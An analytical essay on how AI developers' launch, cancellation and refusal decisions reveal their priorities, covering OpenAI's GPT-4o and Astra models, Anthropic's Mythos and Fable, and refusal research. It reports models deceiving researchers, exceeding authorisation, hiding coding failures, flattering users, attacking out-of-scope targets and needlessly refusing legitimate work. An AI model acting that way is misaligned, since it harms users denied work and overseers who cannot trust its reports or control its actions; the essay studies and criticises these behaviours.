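Before the launch, OpenAI's measurements were good, but some expert testers felt that something was wrong with the model. None had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to launch because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI would probably have lost little by waiting, since it expected the change to be so subtle that it didn't plan to announce the update. A few vague complaints gave it little reason to think harm was likely. If it had thought so, launching for such a small gain would suggest that it cared little about the harm. As it is, the launch is consistent with OpenAI disliking flattery but not expecting it. OpenAI's failure to test for a risk it had already discussed is better evidence of its priorities.

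In November 2025, The New York Times reported, citing employees, that users in the trial had been more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI then launched. In its account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it measures in A/B tests, but doesn't give their weight. People return to a product because it is useful, they enjoy it, or they have come to depend on it. A developer that counts every return as a success will favour a model that encourages dependence, even if nobody at the company wants that. The developer would also earn more from such a model, so the mistake was in OpenAI's commercial interest, at least at first.

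OpenAI completed the launch on Friday 25 April and watched the results over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick reversal is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because by then keeping the update would have damaged users' trust.

The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block one based on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It did not say how bad a model's behaviour would have to be to stop a launch.

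### GPT-6 Astra's delay and release

OpenAI's launch process had changed considerably by September 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level after experts tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser test, the model combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

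Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated Critical, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It had already paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It held back some larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

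OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, a substantial part of the ten weeks between the limited preview of GPT-5.6, its previous main model, and the launch of Astra. It used the pause to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. Almost any developer would have needed to make these changes after its agents had attacked another company, so the pause is only modest evidence of unusual caution.

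OpenAI's continuing monitoring is better evidence of what it values. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors for unauthorised behaviour whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses software tools, at "significant compute cost". It also warned customers that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI was therefore using computing power it could have sold, and making its product more annoying, to reduce the chance of another incident. Another incident would also have hurt its business, so OpenAI may be monitoring partly for commercial reasons.

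OpenAI had also added a blocking alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models had to pass before staff could use them internally. Its blocking evaluations in early 2025 had mostly concerned malicious users, whereas this one concerns what the model itself might do. This changes what can stop OpenAI from deploying a model, but the launch-day summary doesn't give the score a model needs to pass. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which it evidently tracked but didn't treat as a reason to block deployment.

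OpenAI gave Astra first to "a limited set of organizations" and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explained that the company wanted businesses to have time to fix vulnerabilities, though a few days is a short time for that. OpenAI restricted one dangerous use more tightly and for longer. It offered the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people doing defensive work.

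Part of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was that it stayed within its permissions. The company had given models very hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting target nearby to see whether they would attack it instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. A clean record is reassuring, but its strength as evidence depends on the number of tests. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests.

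Six days after the launch, OpenAI added caveats to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how the hacking test was related to the training. It also acknowledged that the lack of observed failures didn't show that the model was reliable in other settings. The people who approved the launch presumably knew all this, but customers deciding on the first day whether to trust the model did not have this information.

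### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

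Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, gave a more measured account. She said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Citing The New York Times, Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the model had not met OpenAI's safety standards. Doing worse than a predecessor and falling below a standard are different reasons for cancelling a model, and the difference became important in November.

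The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o launch. In 2025 OpenAI had mostly just tracked deception, but now deception was one reason it held back a flagship model. OpenAI also gave up more than it would have by delaying the GPT-4o update, because GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to run both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool.

But the two models had very different faults. Users liked the flattering GPT-4o, so OpenAI had to choose between their approval and their interests. Few customers would want an agent that uses their accounts without permission and then misreports what it did. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker that cared only about profit might hold back that car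 too. In cancelling Astra, OpenAI gave up an earlier launch and a more capable model for reliability, which its customers also want. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with another harmful trait that users enjoyed.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford, welcomed the cancellation but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the underlying cause. A developer needs evidence that the improvement holds on other tests.

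### What OpenAI accepted in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The table compares both models with GPT-6 Astra on the two measures that Jain mentioned. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra come from the summary of its system card, which Mowshowitz relayed.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within its authorisation | Worse | Similar on most alignment tests, particularly those of agent work |
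| Reporting its work honestly | Worse | More likely to leave out known obstacles |
| Decision | Cancelled | Released |

The first result for GPT-6.2 Astra is indirect, since the summary covers alignment tests in general and doesn't report authorisation separately. The second is closer to what Jain described, because a model that finishes a job without mentioning what went wrong has reported its work inaccurately. Citing the technology site The New Stack, Owen (2026) wrote in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but Owen could not tell which model it had been compared with. The doubling would also matter much less if that other model's rate were 1% than if it were 20%.

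A rule against releasing any model that did worse than the last one on either measure would explain OpenAI's September decision but not its November one. OpenAI may instead require a fixed level of honesty, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached and GPT-6.1 Astra didn't. It may consider exceeding authorisation the more serious fault, and so still pass a model that was worse only at reporting. Or it may have become less strict after seven weeks without its planned flagship, and eight days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

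A threshold published in advance would help outsiders choose between these explanations, but it is unclear whether OpenAI had published one for either measure. At the time of the cancellation, Barez noted that the company hadn't publicly stated what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. OpenAI was at least testing for hidden obstacles well before the November launch. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's 7 October update on two other models, both have a section called "Blocker Deception". The original GPT-6 Astra card had a section called "Coding Deception" in the same place, so OpenAI had either replaced that test or renamed it.

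A developer that chooses a test in advance but doesn't publish a pass mark can still decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the score. Outsiders could roughly estimate OpenAI's limit if they had both models' scores on the test that led to the cancellation. The limit would lie between the two scores, unless OpenAI had changed it in the meantime.

Early users' experience suggests that the model's problems weren't confined to tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that feedback was mostly negative and that the model often went beyond what users had asked for. This is one reviewer's summary, so it can't show how common the problem is. Altman acknowledged in his launch message that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with", and promised to prioritise that in later releases. OpenAI evidently thought the models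 were already good enough to sell.

A smaller decision before the launch reflects better on OpenAI. SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, tested an early version of the model with some protections turned off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so OpenAI could have argued that no change was necessary, but it repaired this second layer of protection anyway. The finding was not yet public. OpenAI probably expected SecureBio to publish it eventually, but the repair still shows that an outside test could change the product less than three weeks before launch.

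### Other reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

Either concern about safety or concern about legal liability could explain the September cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra had trouble with the same kind of boundary. If OpenAI had released it and a similar attack had followed, the company would have had to explain why it ignored its own tests, and the results could have become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that cared mainly about its legal position would therefore have had a strong reason to cancel, which makes the decision weaker evidence of concern about safety than it would have been before the July attack.

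The attack may also have changed OpenAI's standards. The company reported that it had strengthened its alignment training and thresholds during the pause that followed, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a requirement that earlier models did not have to meet. Raising standards after an accident is compatible with caring about safety, but it makes the cancellation a poor guide to what OpenAI would have done without the attack.

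OpenAI also had political reasons to appear careful. Earlier in September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Releasing a model with known faults a few weeks later would have made that call look insincere. Cancelling the release earned praise from several scientists and may have helped OpenAI argue that it could be trusted to make such decisions itself.

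However, a company that mainly wanted to look restrained would probably have slowed its releases overall. OpenAI published its update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna nine days after the cancellation. On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the cancelled model's series. This suggests that OpenAI objected to one model rather than to launches in general, which fits an explanation based on test results. But less powerful models attract less attention, so the political explanation remains possible.

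The cancellation may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra exactly four weeks after OpenAI cancelled its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its new flagship came 17 to 47 days later than planned. Giving up a few weeks of sales is weaker evidence of caution than abandoning a model with nothing to replace it.

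OpenAI's expectations in September matter more than the eventual delay. If it knew that a better model was nearly finished, it gave up little by cancelling. If it expected months of repairs and finished early, it was prepared to give up more than it eventually did. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a corrected version of GPT-6.1 Astra, in which case the delay was the time needed for the correction. Internal schedules from September would help show what OpenAI expected.

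All of these reasons could have influenced the decision. The cancellation is good evidence that a bad result on honesty or authorisation can now stop a major OpenAI launch, which was not clear in 2025. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would make the same choice if the public were not watching and no successor were close.

### When the government affects a launch

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, announced that only a small group of trusted partners would have access to the model at first. This launch looked cautious too, but OpenAI said in the same document that it was limiting access at the US government's request and that it believed in broad access.

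According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

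The restriction ended in July after more government testing. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. Axios' *Scoop* described the result as a green light, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models, and said companies decide for themselves when to release them.

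The official described the order correctly, but a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. In June the Commerce Department also banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. Seeing this happen to a rival would have given a company good reason to cooperate. But fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because a source told Axios that OpenAI's discussions with the government had begun before Anthropic withdrew the models.

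The limited release of GPT-5.6 therefore reveals more about officials' priorities than about OpenAI's. Altman's objection is slightly more informative about OpenAI, because a company trying to please the government had some reason to keep quiet. It shows that OpenAI wanted a broader launch but not why, since broad access both fits the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity and brings in more customers.

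Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable is even weaker evidence of its values, because Anthropic had little choice. Outsiders know this only because the government's role became public. Someone who looked only at which models were available might count the withdrawal as one of the most cautious decisions of the year.

Government action also makes later release decisions harder to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages that September, it knew that officials had recently intervened in launches of powerful models. It may have restricted access because it thought that was right or because it wanted to avoid another government request. A developer that withheld a model after officials had urged it to launch would provide much clearer evidence of caution.

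### Anthropic's earlier restriction of Mythos

Anthropic restricted a model about two months before the June executive order and the Commerce Department's ban. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding unknown security flaws. According to NCT, a technology news site, Anthropic gave more than 40 partner organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to everyone. Officials may have advised Anthropic privately, but it faced less visible pressure than OpenAI did in June or September, so the decision is better evidence of what Anthropic itself wanted.

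Mythos seems to have been ahead of its competitors in April, since in late June the source who explained the government's concern about GPT-5.6 still described that model's abilities as "Mythos-like". Anthropic could therefore keep Mythos from the public without losing many customers to an equally good model. But a company can charge the most when nobody else has a comparable product, so Anthropic may have given up a lot of revenue by waiting.

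Restricting the model also had commercial benefits. Anthropic could build relationships with large organisations, and news that the model was too dangerous for general release advertised its abilities. A company with limited computing power might restrict an expensive model anyway. Anthropic therefore gave up less by restricting the model than it would have by refusing to release it at all. But these benefits don't fully explain the restriction, because Anthropic could have sold access to any large company that would pay.

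In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved users. OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations at first, but planned to offer it to all paying customers within days. OpenAI had already delayed Astra for several weeks to work on safeguards, so the shorter restriction doesn't prove that it was less careful. A fair comparison would measure how long each company waited after its model was ready to sell and how much of that time it spent making the model safer.

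## What do refusal policies show?

Besides choosing who can use a model at launch, a developer sets a refusal policy that limits what those users can do with it. Refusals are easy for outsiders to observe but harder to interpret, because several parts of a product can produce a refusal and the developer may not have intended it.

### How a refusal is produced

Developers usually start with a written policy on what the model may help with. Staff and contractors use it to judge sample answers. A model trained on these judgments may also decline harmless requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse.

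The developer then adds classifiers, which are programs that look for signs of misuse. Some read the conversation, and others, called activation classifiers, examine the model's internal calculations. OpenAI added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 to detect requests for help with hacking. It also looks for abuse after the fact. GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher-risk, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers.

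A classifier can send a request to another model instead of ending the conversation. Claude Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A researcher who counted only outright refusals would miss these cases.

Some limits on a model's use exist only in a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude is trained to show restraint, has safeguards that can intervene in real time, and comes with a usage policy that customers agree to. On Claude Gov, a version for national security users, the real-time safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for military customers,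 so it relies on their promise to follow it.

### Telling a choice from an accident

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model instead of one made for government. Anthropic worked with its partners and officials to fix the problem. Anthropic had presumably chosen to restrict such requests from the general public, and the restriction obstructed the CDC without anyone intending it.

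An outsider can often tell whether a developer intended a refusal by comparing it with the developer's published policy. The developer probably intended a refusal that the policy calls for. If the policy tells the model to help, training has probably gone wrong, unless the developer also has a different, private policy.

Later versions of the model provide more evidence. Developers retrain each version to some extent, so an accidental refusal may disappear without anyone working on it. If a refusal lasts through several versions, the developer has had several chances to remove it. This test can mislead when the versions share training data, which may produce the same accidental refusal in each.

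The developer's response to complaints is often the most useful evidence, because a company that knows about a needless refusal and could easily fix it, but doesn't, has accepted it. In 2023, after users complained that Llama 2 refused harmless requests, Meta recommended dropping the model's default system prompt. Paul Röttger and colleagues measured the prompt's effect with XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with the prompt and 14% without it, so many of the refusals came from a short set of overcautious instructions that Meta was willing to give up.

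### Harmful help and needless refusal

A developer can make two mistakes with a borderline request: helping someone who will do harm, or refusing someone who won't. Suppose *p* is the chance that the person asking means harm, *H* is how bad it is to help such a person, and *B* is how bad it is to refuse an honest one. Refusing is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or when *p* is above *B*/(*B* + *H*). A developer that refuses whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10% is acting as if harmful help were nine times as bad as a needless refusal. One that refuses above 1% is acting as if it were 99 times as bad.

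Outsiders can't observe this cut-off, but they can sometimes see how often each kind of mistake happens. A change in one rate is hard to interpret without knowing the other. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake without any change in the developer's priorities, while refusing more requests reduces one kind and increases the other.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that refused every request would have scored 100%, and OpenAI gave no matching figure for how often Astra wrongly refused legitimate work.

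Two days before the launch, though, OpenAI acknowledged that its checks could slow or stop even defensive cybersecurity work, and said it expected "more friction than we ultimately intend". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show a security flaw is real. Defenders use these programs to test repairs, but attackers can also adapt them for use in attacks.

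OpenAI therefore knowingly prioritized preventing attacks over defenders' convenience, at least for a while. This choice is consistent with concern for potential victims, but also with concern for OpenAI's reputation, because the public would blame the company far more for one serious attack than for thousands of delayed repairs. The same choice would be better evidence of concern for victims if OpenAI made it in an area where nobody would trace the harm back to the company.

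Anthropic gave a more revealing reason for the needless refusals in Fable 5. It said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Waiting longer might have made the safeguards more accurate, so some honest users had harmless requests refused for the sake of an earlier launch. Many others benefited because they could use the model sooner.

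Anthropic's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but most of the people affected were probably honest. Suppose the rate was 4% and one session in 1,000 was malicious. Even if the safeguards caught every malicious session, they would also interrupt 39 honest sessions for every malicious one. Handing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 harms honest users less than refusing, because they still get an answer. Anthropic can therefore set a lower threshold for triggering its safeguards than a developer that refuses, without caring any less about honest users.

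### Different refusals for different customers

Axios reported that Anthropic offers Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Both versions use the same underlying model, so the public version's extra refusals can't be due to a lack of ability or an accident in training. Anthropic evidently considers the restricted work acceptable in itself but wants to know who is asking for it.

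OpenAI's Daybreak programme also loosens refusals for vetted users. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more advanced tasks.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that, on one set of OpenAI's test requests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5%, Sol with Daybreak Blue with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. The article describes these as requests that defenders usually make, but they probably lean towards advanced work, since OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber for tasks such as finding unknown flaws and combining exploits. Approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference. OpenAI was willing to help with most of these requests only for people it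 had approved to use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained differently.

OpenAI said the new model was a response to security researchers who had met "persistent refusals" with the earlier one. It could have ignored them if it cared only about avoiding blame, or loosened the rules for everybody if it cared only about sales. Instead it vets users, which takes staff time. This is some evidence that OpenAI gives weight both to the harm of refusing legitimate researchers and to the risk of helping attackers. But the programme's customers include organisations with large security budgets, so OpenAI may also have been protecting its revenue.

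The remaining burden falls mainly on people who can't easily prove they are trustworthy. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals, but may ask about their organisation and its cybersecurity work. It also forbids members to resell access or to test systems they neither own nor have permission to test. OpenAI could show how much it values independent researchers by publishing how many apply, how many it approves and how long they wait.

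### Political refusals in Chinese and American models

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, all from 2023 or 2025. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

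Censorship has removed much from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on Chinese text might know less about these subjects even if its developer did nothing to cause that. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. The models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which is hard to explain by weaker technology or different customers. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

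These refusals match a written rule and appear in models released two years apart, so they are probably deliberate. However, they reveal little about what the companies want, because the law gives them little choice. Differences between companies under the same law are more informative. BaiChuan refused almost twice as often as Ernie Bot, perhaps only because its developer was more cautious about the regulator. ChatGLM's low refusal rate is a poor comparison because that version came out before the rules took effect.

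*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a more precise design to test ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its 216 requests were for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Some asked for help organising other people, and others only for help expressing an opinion. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

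| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising others | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. Given the same request with the names changed to Chinese cities, it recommended official channels instead. A model that was merely cautious about politics would have treated the two requests alike.

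The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise support for the government, but only 23.6% of requests to express support for it. Earlier studies found a similar pattern among China's internet censors, who tolerate some criticism but suppress posts that could mobilise people. The models were less selective than the censors, since they also refused 41.7% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. But when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time.

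One explanation is that the developers are being cautious because the rules are vague. A regulator can punish a company for answering too much, while a user who gets a needless refusal can do little about it. But Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out the influence of training data or of safety training on related subjects.

Comparing overall refusal rates by country would have shown much less. Liu and colleagues also gave the models harmful political requests and similarly harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests, but randomly reassigning the country labels produced a difference at least as large 24% of the time. The difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Counting refusals can also understate the restrictions. When the researchers repeated the petition-style requests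 in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23% of them without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

The American models' refusals are harder to explain, because their developers don't need Beijing's approval. The models may have learned to refuse from their training data. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in a widely used training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

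However, if the American models in Liu and colleagues' study had absorbed propaganda, one would expect them to refuse to help express opinions too, and they almost never did. Their refusals to help people organise may instead reflect the risk of arrest in the countries concerned. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-written summary of research, gives some support to the propaganda explanation, reporting that leading American models often refuse to criticise Xi Jinping. These refusals are weak evidence of a developer's values unless it can point to a rule that calls for them.

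### Meta's private rules

In August 2025 Reuters published details of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, more than 200 pages of internal rules for Meta's chatbots. Global News carried the report in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Under the rules, staff and contractors who built and trained the chatbots were to treat "romantic or sensual" conversations with children as acceptable. The rules also allowed a chatbot to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false medical information if it stated that the information was untrue.

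Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which banned sexualised role play with minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them and, by Reuters' account, shortly before it published its report. Senator Markey wrote instead that Meta hadn't revised the rules until the report made them public.

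An error of this kind is possible in such a long document, but the details make it less likely. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules also forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had considered what to allow and had chosen a limit that Meta later wouldn't defend. This is strong evidence that the approval process gave children's safety too little weight, but not that Meta's leaders wanted such conversations.

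Other parts of the rules were much stricter. The chatbots weren't allowed to give definitive legal, medical or financial advice, and had to reject requests for nude images of Taylor Swift. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might well have written these rules, but so could one that also cared about privacy and bad advice.

Stone said that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about. Those passages are better evidence of a deliberate choice than the ones Meta removed, because Meta kept them after a journalist drew attention to them. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. Meta made this change only after public anger had made the old behaviour damaging to the company.

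Meta declined to give Reuters the updated document, so readers of the report couldn't check what had replaced the deleted passages. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and version, along with Meta's refusal policies. Drafts would be especially useful because they could show whether anyone had objected and who had overruled them. Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best available guides to how an AI system will behave. They are also better evidence of a company's priorities than its public policies, since their writers were instructing colleagues and did not expect outsiders to read them.

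### Do models follow the Model Spec?

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, so outsiders can compare its models' behaviour with the rules OpenAI says they should follow. The two can differ considerably, as they did when OpenAI launched a flattering version of GPT-4o.

Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues measured such differences more broadly in *SpecEval* (2025). They took more than 100 statements from developers' published rules, generated requests to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the answers of 16 models. Compliance differed by as much as 20% between developers. Using a company's own model as the judge is a reasonable minimum test because the company can't easily object that a rival misread its rules, but the judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges.

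Some violations are due to the rules themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, wrote requests that forced models to choose between two legitimate values and compared the answers of 12 models. When the models disagreed most, OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec several times as often as in other cases. In many of these cases, the rules contradicted one another or were ambiguous. A refusal in such a case may follow one rule and break another, so it shows which rule took priority after training but not whether OpenAI intended that.

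Both studies predate October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, so neither measures how well current models follow the current text. OpenAI could show this by publishing how often its models break each rule, including how often they refuse requests that they should answer under the Spec.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Most refusals cost a developer very little, but in 2026 Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer because it would not drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic did allow the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

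That autumn the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI would make possible. The Pentagon replied that the limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also objected to giving any supplier a veto over the military.

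On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label.

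Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions under different supply chain laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. She noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc (2026) reported the majority's view that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s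 Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree.

The judges also viewed Claude's own refusals differently. The appeals court's majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and counted this in the Pentagon's favour. Lin found nothing to suggest malice or negligence in the CDC's trouble with the commercial model, and considered it a fixable mismatch between product and customer. If the majority had the same incident in mind, it treated that mismatch as a sign of Anthropic's intentions.

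Anthropic knew about the threatened penalty before it refused, and could have avoided it by accepting the Pentagon's terms. A company that had adopted the two limits only for show would probably have given them up. The refusal is therefore much stronger evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose business over these uses than a published policy would be. An outsider can draw this inference without knowing which court was right about the penalty.

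Anthropic may have expected to lose less than it did. Hegseth had also threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, so the company could reasonably have doubted that he would ban it as a danger. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic later gave the court evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars to cancellations. But Anthropic produced this estimate after the decision, and a company seeking relief has a reason to present a high figure.

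Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that refusing may also have helped it recruit and keep staff. Although the limits were narrow and Anthropic couldn't have detected a violation, the Pentagon fought hard to remove them, which suggests that it expected them to matter.

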